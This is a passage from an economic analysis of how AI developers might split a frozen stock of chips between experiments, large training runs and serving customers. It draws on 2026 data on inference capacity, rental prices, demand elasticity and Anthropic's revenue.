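The main objection is that experiments make a large run worth doing. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, on the need to be sure "that you've algorithmically got the right thing" before paying for a long pretraining run. Anthropic has a team for this, called Science of Scaling. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* covers a 2026 conference where the team's leader, Ted Moskovitz, said it uses experiments to reduce uncertainty before the company commits the computing.

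Grok 4 is the usual example of a very large training run that disappointed. xAI pretrained it on more data than any other model at the time, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. According to Transformer, some observers suspect that xAI lacked the better training methods other laboratories had. The comparison shows that size alone doesn't secure a lead, but it can't establish that xAI ran too few experiments, because the company was also younger than its rivals and may have known less to begin with.

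A larger final run also requires more computing for tests. Epoch AI reports evidence that much of the measured gain from better methods may come from a few changes that help more as training computing grows. A developer that tested only small models could miss or misjudge such a change. Suppose it wants a derisking run with a tenth of the final run's FLOP. A final run of 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need a trial of 2.7 × 10²⁵, while one of 2.7 × 10²⁷ would need a trial of 2.7 × 10²⁶, as much as the whole smaller run. A developer that kept this standard would have to enlarge its experiments along with the final run, so it could not free computing for the run by cutting them.

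The same evidence also supports the case for diversion. Epoch AI suggests that most progress in training methods may come from better data. A developer with good data and a recipe that already works at large scale could repeat that recipe with more computing and would need fewer new experiments than one trying an untested design.

### How far progress depends on experiments

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If σ is high, more or better researchers can make up for fewer experiments. If it is zero, researchers and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions, and a shortage of computing slows progress no matter how many researchers a company has.

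Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing. In their baseline model, the two are strong substitutes. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of experiments near the frontier, σ is about zero. Their data on wages and research computing were limited. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the findings inconclusive and proposes that laboratories randomly vary the amounts of labor and computing they give teams and observe the results. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

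*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining improvements that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used, and estimates the computing behind each. Among the improvements that took significant resources, the computing required doubled every year. Even so, Barnett concludes that caps on computing alone would probably not slow innovation dramatically. But a cap limits the size of each project, while diversion would reduce the total computing a developer has for all its projects. The list also leaves out reinforcement learning, where much of the recent progress has been.

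Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that falls between Whitfill and Wu's two results:

software progress ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

The formula comes from Ryan Greenblatt, and its exponents are assumed rather than measured. Tadepalli applies it to a report in which METR, an independent evaluator, attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. A company has good reason to buy more computing for researchers who become more productive, and once Tadepalli accounts for this, AI's share falls below half. The formula also implies that each experiment becomes more valuable as AI does more of the researchers' work, so a developer with capable research agents would give up more by diverting its research chips than it would have a few years ago.

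The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much research progress the developer would lose to one enlarged run, if final runs normally take a tenth of research computing and the number of researchers stays the same. The table shows this loss in days of progress over a 120-day run, first by the formula and then on the harsher assumption that progress falls in proportion to experimental computing.

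| Share of research chips in the run | Days lost, by the formula | Days lost, in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 9 | 20 |
| Half | 28 | 53 |
| All | 120 | 120 |

The harsher assumption may overstate the loss. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains that parallel research efforts partly duplicate each other, so doubling the effort less than doubles the rate of progress. By the same logic, a developer that halves its research effort slows its progress by less than half, especially if it drops the least promising projects first.

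AI may also get better at choosing which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts at this task. Claude Opus 5.0 used experimental computing 1.38 times as efficiently when the software made it keep thinking between experiments, but the 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. The extra thinking raised the total cost by 53%. Under a freeze, thinking and experiments would compete for the same chips, and given that increase, the developer might do better to run more experiments.

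### One large run or a series

Raising the run's share from a tenth of the research chips to half gives it five times the computing but delays research progress by 28 to 53 days. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given result tenfold every year, a 53-day delay would leave the next model needing about 1.4 times as much computing as it otherwise would. For a single run, that loss is small compared with the fivefold gain, provided the recipe works at the larger size. The objection is strongest against a developer that starts the run before testing the recipe, and much weaker against one that finishes its tests and then postpones work on the next model.

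A developer behind the leaders may need fewer experiments. Epoch AI describes three ways a laboratory with less computing can keep up. It can invent better methods faster than its rivals, copy their methods, or train on text that their models produce. Copying and training on rivals' output mainly help it catch up, and they narrow the gap only if they help the follower more than the leader. Denain and Wu's figures give little support to the idea that followers already save much on experiments. MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude, did spend a larger share on final runs than OpenAI, but its share was close to OpenAI's when the Hailuo models were excluded. Z.ai was also behind the leaders, and its share was close to OpenAI's. If the leaders suspended their own research to train larger models, followers would also have fewer new methods to copy.

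The case is weaker for a series of enlarged runs. A developer that kept half its research chips in final runs all year would lose 12 weeks of research progress by Tadepalli's formula, or 23 weeks if progress falls in proportion to research computing. It would lose as much again the next year. Each new model would gain less from better methods, and under a freeze it would be trained on no more chips than the last one.

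Todd makes a related point about Anthropic, whose sudden improvement might have come from an unusually large increase in training computing. Such an increase brings future capabilities forward, but the company can't keep repeating it. If the number of chips is fixed, going from a tenth of the research chips to all of them makes a run ten times larger. At the fivefold annual growth of recent years, developers would use up that tenfold increase in about 17 months.

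Training for longer could let the same research chips supply a larger run. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training computing since 2018 to longer training times. Half the research chips could do as much training in 240 days as all of them could in 120, while the other half kept running experiments. But the model would come out four months later, and the developer would have to choose the training recipe before seeing the results of those experiments. Once a run uses all the research chips for as long as the developer is willing to wait, any further increase has to come from the chips that serve customers.

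## The view that demand for reasoning models would hold the chips

A developer may find it hard to take chips away from serving, because reasoning models and agents need more chips for each customer's request. If their use keeps growing, serving could fill a frozen stock within a year or two and then compete for the chips that developers use for research.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

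Serving a request has two stages. In prefill, the chips process all the prompt's tokens at once and store intermediate results for each token in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. In decode, the chips generate the answer one token at a time. For every new token, they must fetch the model's parameters and the stored results from memory.

Arithmetic speed limits prefill, because the chips use each parameter they fetch on thousands of prompt tokens. Decode does much less arithmetic with each parameter it fetches, so it is usually limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves from memory to the chip's processors.

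Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how long Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters, takes to generate an answer on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes and the rack can read 576 terabytes per second, so one pass over the parameters takes about 0.87 milliseconds. An answer of 1,000 tokens needs 1,000 passes, which take about 0.87 seconds.

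The rack can share each pass among many users, producing one new token for each of them. Suppose that B users each send a prompt of 8,000 tokens and receive an answer of 1,000. In Epoch AI's simplified model, the time for the whole batch in milliseconds is

time = the larger of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B

The first expression is the time for arithmetic, 1 millisecond per user to read the prompt and 0.5 to write the answer. The second is the time for memory traffic. Only the larger one counts because the rack can use chunked prefill, which means reading some users' prompts while it waits for memory on other users' answers. The rack writes about 109,000 tokens per second with 100 users and about 667,000 with 869. Above 869 users, arithmetic is the limit, and adding users only slows the answers.

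### Why reasoning and agents take more chip time

A long chain of reasoning makes decode longer. In the example, a full rack spends 1.5 milliseconds on each request. If the model writes 9,000 tokens of reasoning before the same answer, decode takes at least 5 milliseconds and the whole request takes at least 6, four times as long as before. The real increase is larger because the cache grows as the model writes, and the chips must read all of it for each new token.

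Agents add work to both stages because their prompts can be long, with instructions, the files they are working on and a record of their earlier steps. Kimi's cache is about 0.28 gigabytes for a prompt of 8,000 tokens and 4.5 gigabytes for one of 128,000. Prefill also takes more computation, because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, work that grows with the square of the prompt's length.

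The blog tianpan.co (2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to many companies' models, where the average prompt grew fourfold in 13 months. The blog attributes this growth to programmers filling whatever space a model offers. Their software may add 20,000 to 100,000 tokens of retrieved documents to a question, or load a project's entire code. Some agents also start several others, each with its own prompt.

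Growth in the number of users multiplies these effects. Lennart Heim, an AI policy expert who cofounded Epoch AI, estimates in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* that ten times as many people each using AI ten times as heavily would need close to 100 times the computing power.

### How much the installed chips could serve

Epoch AI used its model to estimate how many tokens the world's newest Nvidia chips could generate. It counted all the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025, about 3.4 million chips with roughly 40% of the world's AI computing capacity. The estimate assumes that all of them serve Kimi K2.6 and that each user receives at least 35 tokens per second. It also assumes speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next few tokens and the main model checks them in one pass. Speculative decoding raises total output by 1.6 to 2 times.

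Real chips fall short of their peak speeds, so Epoch AI calibrated the model on 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which seems to share K2.6's architecture. The runs came from InferenceX, a public collection that SemiAnalysis maintains. The predicted speeds best matched the measured ones when Epoch AI assumed that chips reach 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The calibration lowered the estimate for a GB200 rack from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000. The benchmark runs with the highest output used far fewer than 72 chips, so the figure for a full rack is an extrapolation.

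| Tokens read and written per request | Written per second, all chips | Read and written per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 0.5 billion | 65 billion |

Output falls by 70% from short to medium prompts because the chips spend more of their time processing input, although they process nearly as many tokens in total. With very long prompts, the total falls too, because each token takes more arithmetic.

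The lowest figure is probably too low for agents. Epoch AI treats every request as new, but an agent's successive prompts are mostly the same text, so a server that keeps the cache only has to process what was added. Other assumptions are too generous, because many of these chips are used for research or recommendation systems rather than for serving language models, and Epoch AI guesses that Kimi K2.6 is considerably smaller than GPT-5.5, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

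### Demand growth once supply stops

Google recently reported processing 1.2 billion tokens per second. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Exponential View that all providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion per second. Both totals have been growing about tenfold a year. Capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year, all of it from adding chips and replacing old designs with better ones, which a freeze would stop. Chips sold but not yet installed would not add to this capacity, because Epoch AI's estimate already includes them.

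Epoch AI compares the 5 billion with the number of tokens the chips could write, and finds enough capacity for short and medium prompts but not for very long ones. But Google's figure very likely includes tokens that the models read. If the worldwide figure does too, it should be compared with the last column of the table, and the chips had much more spare capacity. If demand grew tenfold a year, it would fill the chips in the number of months shown below.

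| Prompt length | Supply growing 3.4-fold a year | Frozen supply |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 40 | 19 |
| 25,000 tokens | 38 | 18 |
| 128,000 tokens | 28 | 13 |

A freeze would cut the time until demand fills the chips by more than half, but the dates are much less certain. If only a quarter of these chips serve language models and the typical model needs four times as much chip time as Kimi K2.6, demand would fill the chips in about four months with short prompts, and would already exceed capacity with very long ones.

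Epoch AI also estimated potential demand from software engineers, who are among the heaviest users. Meta's staff used about a million output tokens each per day, and Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day, enough for about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. If every engineer in the world who uses AI daily matched these rates, they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second. The upper end is eight times the capacity for very long prompts, but it is based on all of these engineers spending as much as one rich company's limit allows.

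Token counts are also an imperfect guide to chip time. Google's total includes the summaries in its search results, which may come from small models. If small models account for most of the growth, the computing needed for serving has grown less than tenfold a year. Longer prompts, however, increase the computing needed per token.

### The shortage of 2026

Demand for serving outgrew some developers' capacity in 2026. In late March, according to Scientific American, heavy users of Claude began reaching their five-hour limits in 20 minutes. Anthropic made use at peak hours count more toward those limits and stopped some outside tools from drawing on its flat-rate subscriptions. Several weeks earlier, it had lowered a default setting for how the model thinks in Claude Code, its programming tool. OpenAI was closing Sora while the weekly number of developers using Codex, its programming tool,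 rose to four million.

Chips also became more expensive to rent. Over the three months to early December, the hourly price of Nvidia's B200 rose from $6.38 to $8.92 in data from Ornn and from $5.52 to $6.62 in data from SemiAnalysis (Сизов 2026, *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*).

Heim expects companies to raise prices eventually, but said that for now they prefer usage limits, which let everybody keep using the product. They can also send easy questions to a cheaper model or make a smaller model the default. These measures free chips without turning customers away completely.

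The shortage is good evidence that customers can use all the chips offered to them, but weak evidence that companies would put serving ahead of research. Anthropic limited its customers' use in the same half-year that serving made up less than a third of its computing bill, by Downing's account. It could have eased the limits by moving chips from research, but evidently chose to keep most of its computing there, though it bought extra short-term capacity the following quarter.

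Limits at peak hours also mean that some chips are less busy at other times. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, notes that Anthropic's restrictions covered 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time, when Europeans and Americans are both at work, and aimed to move use to hours with more spare capacity. A developer could generate synthetic data or reinforcement-learning attempts in those quieter hours, much as DeepSeek moved machines to research at night.

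### Spare servers at the end of the year

By November, parts of the rental market had loosened. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply. Brokers said some AI startups were quietly trying to rent out servers they no longer needed, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute* (McKay, 2026) reports that one of these startups was a well-known company earning tens of millions of dollars a month from its main AI business.

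Rental prices for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most of these contracts. In 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), SemiAnalysis attributes the fall to new supply rather than weaker demand. Nvidia and its partners are bringing more than 600 megawatts of capacity online, and SpaceX is building up to 3 gigawatts. New American export rules have also put about 300 megawatts previously rented to foreign customers back on the market. In a freeze, only those 300 megawatts would be available, because the rest depends on new chips.

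SpaceX cut its rent for small groups of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per GPU to $10–12, according to 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's older H200s. A developer that expected to need every available chip for its customers would be less likely to give these up, though Anthropic may have newer chips coming that serve the same customers at lower cost.

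SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said prices were falling for groups of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer, while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive (EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026)). SpaceX rents out large clusters, so Musk has a financial interest in this account being believed. If he is right, the scarcest chips at the end of 2026 were those best suited to large training runs, which we would not expect if serving were displacing training.

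Musk has also asked to rent GB300s that are already running, to serve users of SpaceX's Grok models. That would let SpaceX train on all of Colossus II except the part it rents to others. Under a freeze, a developer could still separate its serving and training this way, but another company would have to give up the chips.

### Inference for customers and inference for training

Growth in inference doesn't always go to serving customers, because developers also need inference to make new models. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers what would happen if most of the growth went to one use or the other.

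Ord suggests that a tenfold increase in inference for customers improves results about as much as a fivefold increase in pretraining. Estimates in the studies behind this rule of thumb range from threefold to tenfold. A developer pretrains a model once but must supply the compute for longer reasoning every time someone uses it. If each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks.

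The amount of reasoning customers can use is limited. Ord observes that it helps most with problems whose answers are easy to check, such as those in mathematics and programming, and with work that takes people a long time. With many methods, more reasoning eventually stops improving the results. A developer short of chips could therefore shorten the reasoning on easier requests and lose little quality.

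In inference for training, a model that reasons at length produces examples for a new model to learn from. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. It played 25,000 games against itself, using its neural network thousands of times to search through possible moves. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the results of the search directly. The improved network could guide a new search, and the cycle repeated.

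This second kind of inference increases the number of chips needed for training. It may also reduce the number needed for serving, because a model that has learned to reach an answer directly needs less reasoning to give it to a customer. A developer with a frozen stock could move chips from serving to training for a few months and make up for some of them with a model that takes less compute to serve. But customers might give the new model harder tasks, which would keep the chips busy.

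In February 2025, after reports that larger pretraining runs were bringing only modest gains, Ord described one possible future in which nearly all growth would shift to customer use. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept spending heavily on research since then, which doesn't fit that scenario.

### Efficiency gains that would survive a freeze

Epoch AI's figure of 3.4-fold growth in capacity leaves out improvements in software and model design, which would be the only source of growth under a freeze. Developers could still use techniques such as chunked prefill and speculative decoding, which work on chips that are already installed. They would no longer get gains from newer chips, such as the 1.5-fold increase in arithmetic per second from a rack of GB200s to a rack of GB300s.

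Better engineering alone can add only limited speed to a well-run system. In Epoch AI's model, removing every inefficiency would raise a GB200 rack's output from 400,000 tokens per second to 640,000, a 1.6-fold gain. Demand growing tenfold a year would absorb that gain in two and a half months. Less efficient operators have more to gain, since the benchmark runs were on average five times slower than the theoretical speed.

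Larger gains require changes to the model itself. Kimi K2.6 keeps its cache in compressed form, which roughly triples one part of the arithmetic in decode but greatly reduces memory traffic. The tradeoff is worthwhile because memory is usually the bottleneck in decode.

OpenAI's engineers say they have found a way to halve the cost of running its models, according to a report in The Information (summarized in Hess, 2026, *OpenAI engineers claim to discover way to cut inference costs in half*). Serving took about half of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. If the saving applies to all serving and comes from using half as many chips, OpenAI could free about 436,000 H100e with no change in use. That is enough for a training run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 120 days. But if use grows tenfold a year, it doubles in about 110 days, so OpenAI would have to hold the freed chips back from customers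 to finish the run.

Smaller models offer another way to save. In May 2026, Kimi K2.6 scored close to what GPT-5 had achieved the previous August, and GPT-5.5's output tokens cost 7.5 times as much as Kimi's. Epoch AI expects a shortage to push everyday users toward models like Kimi, leaving the largest ones for work that justifies their price, such as programming. Prices diverged in this way in July, when Anthropic launched Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5, and OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% five days later, as *There's not enough AI* recounts.

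These savings also depend on research computing, which developers need to design and train the cheaper models. A developer that switched its research chips to serving customers during a shortage would meet more demand at first, but its serving costs would then fall more slowly.

### Whether cheaper serving frees chips

Cheaper serving frees chips only if customers don't use the savings to buy more. The 19th-century economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient use of coal could raise the amount burned, an effect now known as the Jevons paradox. Whether it applies here depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which measures how strongly use responds to price. If the price of a token falls in line with its computing cost, then

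chips needed for serving ∝ (tokens per chip)^(ε − 1)

At an elasticity of 1, doubling tokens per chip doubles use and frees no chips. At 1.2, customers need 15% more chips, and at 0.8 they need 13% fewer.

Most of the evidence puts elasticity above 1, though not always by much. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimate that it is just above 1 in the short run and conclude that this leaves limited scope for a Jevons effect. It could be higher over longer periods. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that lower prices make new uses worthwhile, so the chips can stay congested even as serving becomes more efficient.

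EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that OpenRouter's own measure of elasticity fell from 5.5 in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth up to mid-November. Between early January and mid-November, paid use on the platform rose 44-fold and spending rose 7.6-fold. In the most recent four weeks, use rose by 39% while spending barely changed. Comparisons of use and price like these tend to overstate elasticity because they include growth that would have happened without lower prices, such as growth from better models, so the true elasticity may be below 1 by now.

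Similarly, token use among businesses in data from Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, rose 11.1-fold while their spending rose 4.7-fold, according to Tunguz (2026), *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* Spending has since slowed sharply, according to Phillips (2026), *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, said that the companies using AI most were slowing their spending fastest, because a fairly cheap model can now do much of their work. If they are moving to smaller models, their demand for chips may be growing much more slowly than their token use.

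However, spending is an unreliable guide to how many chips are needed. Phillips attributes part of the fall in token prices to a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. When a developer lowers its price by accepting a smaller profit, each token still takes as much computing as before, so the extra use requires more chips even if spending stays flat.

Prices would probably rise in a freeze. If demand at the old price grew tenfold in a year and its price elasticity was 1.2, the price would have to rise nearly sevenfold to keep use within capacity, assuming each chip produced no more tokens than before. If software doubled each chip's output, the price would still have to rise nearly fourfold. Many customers would switch to smaller models or give up their less valuable uses long before that, but even half that rise would increase the revenue a developer lost with each chip it diverted from serving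 to training.

A single developer faces more elastic demand than the industry as a whole, because it can win customers from rivals. OpenAI discounted two models for less than three weeks in the summer of 2026. Their daily use on OpenRouter rose 5.6-fold and 13.8-fold, according to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, and most of the market share they gained came from other developers. Under a freeze, a developer that made serving cheaper and passed on the savings could therefore need more chips for its own customers, while its rivals needed fewer.

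## The view that firms would balance lost sales against better models

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic limited its customers' use while most of its computing budget went to research. An economist wouldn't find this odd, because a developer that treats training as an investment moves a chip out of serving whenever the chip would add more to later revenue by improving the next model than it earns from customers now. The developer stops when the last chip is worth the same in either use. The same comparison applies to experiments, so a developer would drop its least useful ones before turning away a customer who pays more than those experiments are worth.

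### How training and serving replace each other

A developer can often reach the same quality of answer either by training a model more or by using more compute for each request. Overtraining means training a smaller model on more text than the developer would choose if it were minimizing training compute alone, so that each request takes less compute. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, also increases training compute and reduces serving compute. Repeated sampling does the reverse. The model answers the same question many times and a checker picks the best answer, so the model needs less training. Longer reasoning can also make up for less training, but it uses more tokens per request.

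Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that developers should use comparable amounts of computing for training and serving, because extra training can reduce the computing needed for serving. Suppose a developer uses 1 unit for training and 100 for serving. If ten times as much training lets it give equally good answers with a tenth of the serving computing, it will use 10 units for each, and its total will fall from 101 to 20.

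More generally, suppose that β orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more training computing save α orders of magnitude of serving computing. A developer then reaches a given quality with the least total computing by devoting a share α/(α + β) of it to training. For a small change that keeps quality the same, raising training computing T by β percent adds βT/100, and cutting serving computing S by α percent saves αS/100. If these amounts differ, the developer can lower the total by shifting one way or the other. At the minimum they are equal, so βT = αS, which gives the share.

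Epoch AI takes the size of the trades from a 2023 survey by Villalobos and Atkinson, who estimated the most that each technique can shift. The last column below shows the result of applying the rule to those limits, assuming each trade is equally good over its whole range.

| Technique | Largest change in training | Largest change in serving | Best training share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | 16-fold | 5-fold | 37% |
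| Pruning (removing less useful parameters) | about 10-fold | about 10-fold | 50% |
| Searching through moves in a game | 40-fold | 40-fold | 50% |
| Repeated sampling, costly checks | 10-fold | 28-fold | 59% |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checks | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold | 67% |

The shares are all between about a third and two-thirds. Spending ten times as much on one use as on the other would be justified only if a tenfold increase in training saved more than ten orders of magnitude of serving, or less than a tenth of an order of magnitude, and none of the estimates is close to either figure.

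The argument is weaker if developers have already exhausted the techniques that reduce serving compute. Serving could then use most of their compute, with no more efficient alternative available. Some trade-offs between training and serving compute also shrink as models improve. In games, for instance, search adds almost nothing once a program plays nearly perfectly.

### A formula for the best split

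A simple formula, offered here as an illustration, shows what the argument implies when the chip stock stops growing. Let C be a developer's total computing over some period, T the part it uses for training and N the number of requests it answers. Suppose that

quality = a·ln(T) + b·ln((C − T)/N)

The logarithms mean that each doubling of training adds the same amount to quality, and so does each doubling of serving computing per request. The constants a and b set the size of the two effects. Moving one more unit of computing into training adds a/T to quality and takes away b/(C − T). Quality is highest where these are equal:

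a/T = b/(C − T), so T/C = a/(a + b)

The number of requests, N, does not affect the result because ln((C − T)/N) equals ln(C − T) − ln(N), and ln(N) is the same however much the developer allocates to training. The result matches Epoch AI's rule, with a/b in place of α/β.

Ord's rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in inference improves results about as much as a fivefold increase in pretraining, which gives a training share of 59%. The range of estimates behind the rule gives shares of 50% to 68%.

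Getting the split somewhat wrong does little harm. If a and b are equal, the best share is half. A developer that puts 70% into training gets the same quality as one that has 8% fewer chips but splits them evenly. At 90%, the loss is equivalent to 40% of the chips. Developers can therefore divide their computing quite differently without losing much quality, and the formula is a poor guide to whether a particular developer should move another tenth of its chips.

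### What the formula implies under a freeze

The best split between training and inference does not depend on the size of the chip stock or the number of requests, so a developer would have no reason to change it under a freeze. Growth in demand would reduce the computing available for each answer. With Ord's figures, ten times as many requests on the same chips would lower quality as much as cutting training to a fifth. But moving chips between training and inference would not help, because at the best split a move in either direction makes the answers worse.

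Whether developers are near the best split now depends on what counts as training. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $480 million on final training runs and nearly four times as much, $1.8 billion, on serving. If final runs still took about a tenth of research spending in 2025, serving cost ten times as much as final runs that year. By Epoch AI's rule, OpenAI should then have made its final runs much larger. But experiments and synthetic data also improve models, and if they count as training, OpenAI split its 2025 spending about evenly between training and serving. The broader definition is more sensible because experiments determine how much a developer gains from each operation in the final run, but it doesn't settle how large that run should be.

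The tradeoff also affects which developers would end up with the chips. Another Epoch AI article starts from the premise that a developer trains a model once and can then run as many copies as its chips allow. It treats output as proportional to S × T^c, where S is serving compute, T is training compute, and c is the number of orders of magnitude of serving that one order of magnitude of training can replace. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. At that value, a developer with twice the chips can double both training and serving and produce four times as much.

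A developer with twice as many chips would then gain twice as much output from one more chip, so large developers could outbid small ones for rented capacity. Epoch AI's calculation assumes that prices stay the same as output rises. The advantage would be smaller if prices fell, and it would disappear once further training stopped improving the model at the task in question.

### Where the formula breaks down

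The formula counts chip time over a whole period, but customers need service every day. A developer could give half its chip time to training by training on all its chips for 100 days out of every 200 and on none for the rest. The formula treats this as equal to training on half the chips all the time, but customers would leave during 100 days without service.

A model also keeps earning revenue after its training run ends, so firms should weigh the cost of the run against the revenue from all the serving the model will do. Under a freeze, models would probably stay in use longer because their replacements would arrive more slowly, which would give a larger run more time to pay for itself. Epoch AI also notes that computing gets cheaper over time, which favors postponing expense by spending less on training and more on serving. If no new chips arrived, developers would lose most of that reason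 to wait.

The developer also partly controls the number of requests, because it can raise prices or refuse customers. It would therefore compare revenue, not just the quality of its answers, when dividing computing between training and serving. Suppose it uses T of its total computing C for training, each request takes a fixed amount of computing, and the price customers will pay is proportional to T^c. Revenue is then proportional to (C − T) × T^c, and the best training share is c/(1 + c), where c now measures how quickly willingness to pay rises with training. If ten times as much training lets the developer charge twice as much, c is 0.30 and the best share is 23%. If it can charge five times as much, the share is 41%. Even when a technique saves a great deal of serving computing, its effect on revenue depends on how much customers will pay for the improvement.

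Customers compare a model with its rivals, so what they will pay depends on what other developers do. If every developer enlarges its training run at once, all the models improve and no developer gains much of a lead. Anthropic's third quarter suggests that relative quality matters. Its revenue growth fell to 47%, from 144% in the second quarter, and Mowshowitz links the slowdown partly to a weak period for its models. Users disliked several versions of Opus, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. But growth rates usually fall as a company gets larger, and some people also blame a seasonal dip in use, so we can't tell how much revenue the weaker models cost.

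### What a diversion would cost Anthropic

According to Sacra, Anthropic had third-quarter revenue of $16.956 billion and a computing and infrastructure expense of $9.863 billion. The estimate for the first half of the year put serving at no more than a third of that expense. If serving also took a third in the third quarter, it cost about $3.3 billion, and each dollar spent on it brought in about $5.20 of revenue.

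The true revenue per dollar spent on serving could be lower. If Anthropic used all of its $5 billion of short-term capacity and a third of the rest for customers, serving would have cost $6.6 billion and each dollar would have brought in only $2.60. For the second quarter, the same method gives at least $6.20, based on the $5.6 billion that *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports for computing. In 2025 the figure was about $1.67.

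Lost sales can be estimated from revenue without knowing the serving cost. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $184 million a day. If every serving chip earns the average, moving 10% of them to training for 100 days loses $1.8 billion in sales, and moving 30% loses $5.5 billion. Anthropic would save almost nothing on the chips, since it would still be using and paying for them. Even if it left them idle, it would owe most of the money, because 70% of the $630 billion in its computing deals is non-cancellable, according to Tully.

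To find how large a run these chips could support, assume that an H100e costs $2 an hour, within the range that Denain and Wu used. Serving costs of $3.3 billion then correspond to about 745,000 H100e. At 30% utilisation over 100 days, the run sizes are:

- 10% of serving chips: 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP
- 30% of serving chips: 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly more than Grok 4

The larger diversion would use about $1.1 billion of chip time, but the lost sales would be five times that. Anthropic's accounts would show this opportunity cost as lower revenue, not as a separate expense.

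The $5.5 billion loss could still be worthwhile. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $68 billion a year, so the better model would recover the loss if it raised revenue by 8% for a year. If Anthropic's ordinary final run uses a tenth of its research computing, adding 30% of the serving chips makes the run 2.5 times as large. The diversion would then pay for itself if each tenfold increase in training computing let Anthropic earn about 22% more from the same serving chips. If rivals caught up after six months, the better model would have to raise revenue by 16%.

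Under a freeze on chip supply, the extra revenue from a better model would have to come mainly from higher prices or from the model needing less compute to run. The developer could not serve the customers a better model attracts on new chips, as it can while supply grows.

But Anthropic could enlarge the training run without losing any sales by taking chips from research instead of serving. If two-thirds of its computing goes to research, 15% of its research chips would add as much to the run as 30% of its serving chips. Research agents may be making those research chips more valuable, though. According to an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month.

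### Why the last chip earns less than the average one

The $1.8 billion and $5.5 billion figures assume that the chips Anthropic moves earn as much revenue as the ones it keeps. But a developer that chose which requests to drop would start with those that bring in the least revenue per hour of chip time. Suppose that revenue falls steadily from the highest-earning serving chip to the lowest. The table shows how the loss over 100 days depends on how steeply revenue falls.

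| Serving chips moved | All chips earn the average | From 1.5 times the average to half of it | From twice the average to nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.8 billion | $1.0 billion | $0.2 billion |
| 30% | $5.5 billion | $3.6 billion | $1.7 billion |

Rental prices offer some evidence of how much the last serving chip earns. On the $2 assumption, Anthropic's average serving chip earned about $10.30 per H100e-hour in the third quarter. In early December, a B200 rented for $6.62 to $8.92 an hour, depending on the source, or roughly $2.60 to $3.50 per H100e-hour if it is about as fast as a GPU in the GB200. A company that can rent at this price will keep adding chips until the last one earns about that much, which is between a quarter and a third of the average. The losses would then lie between the last two columns.

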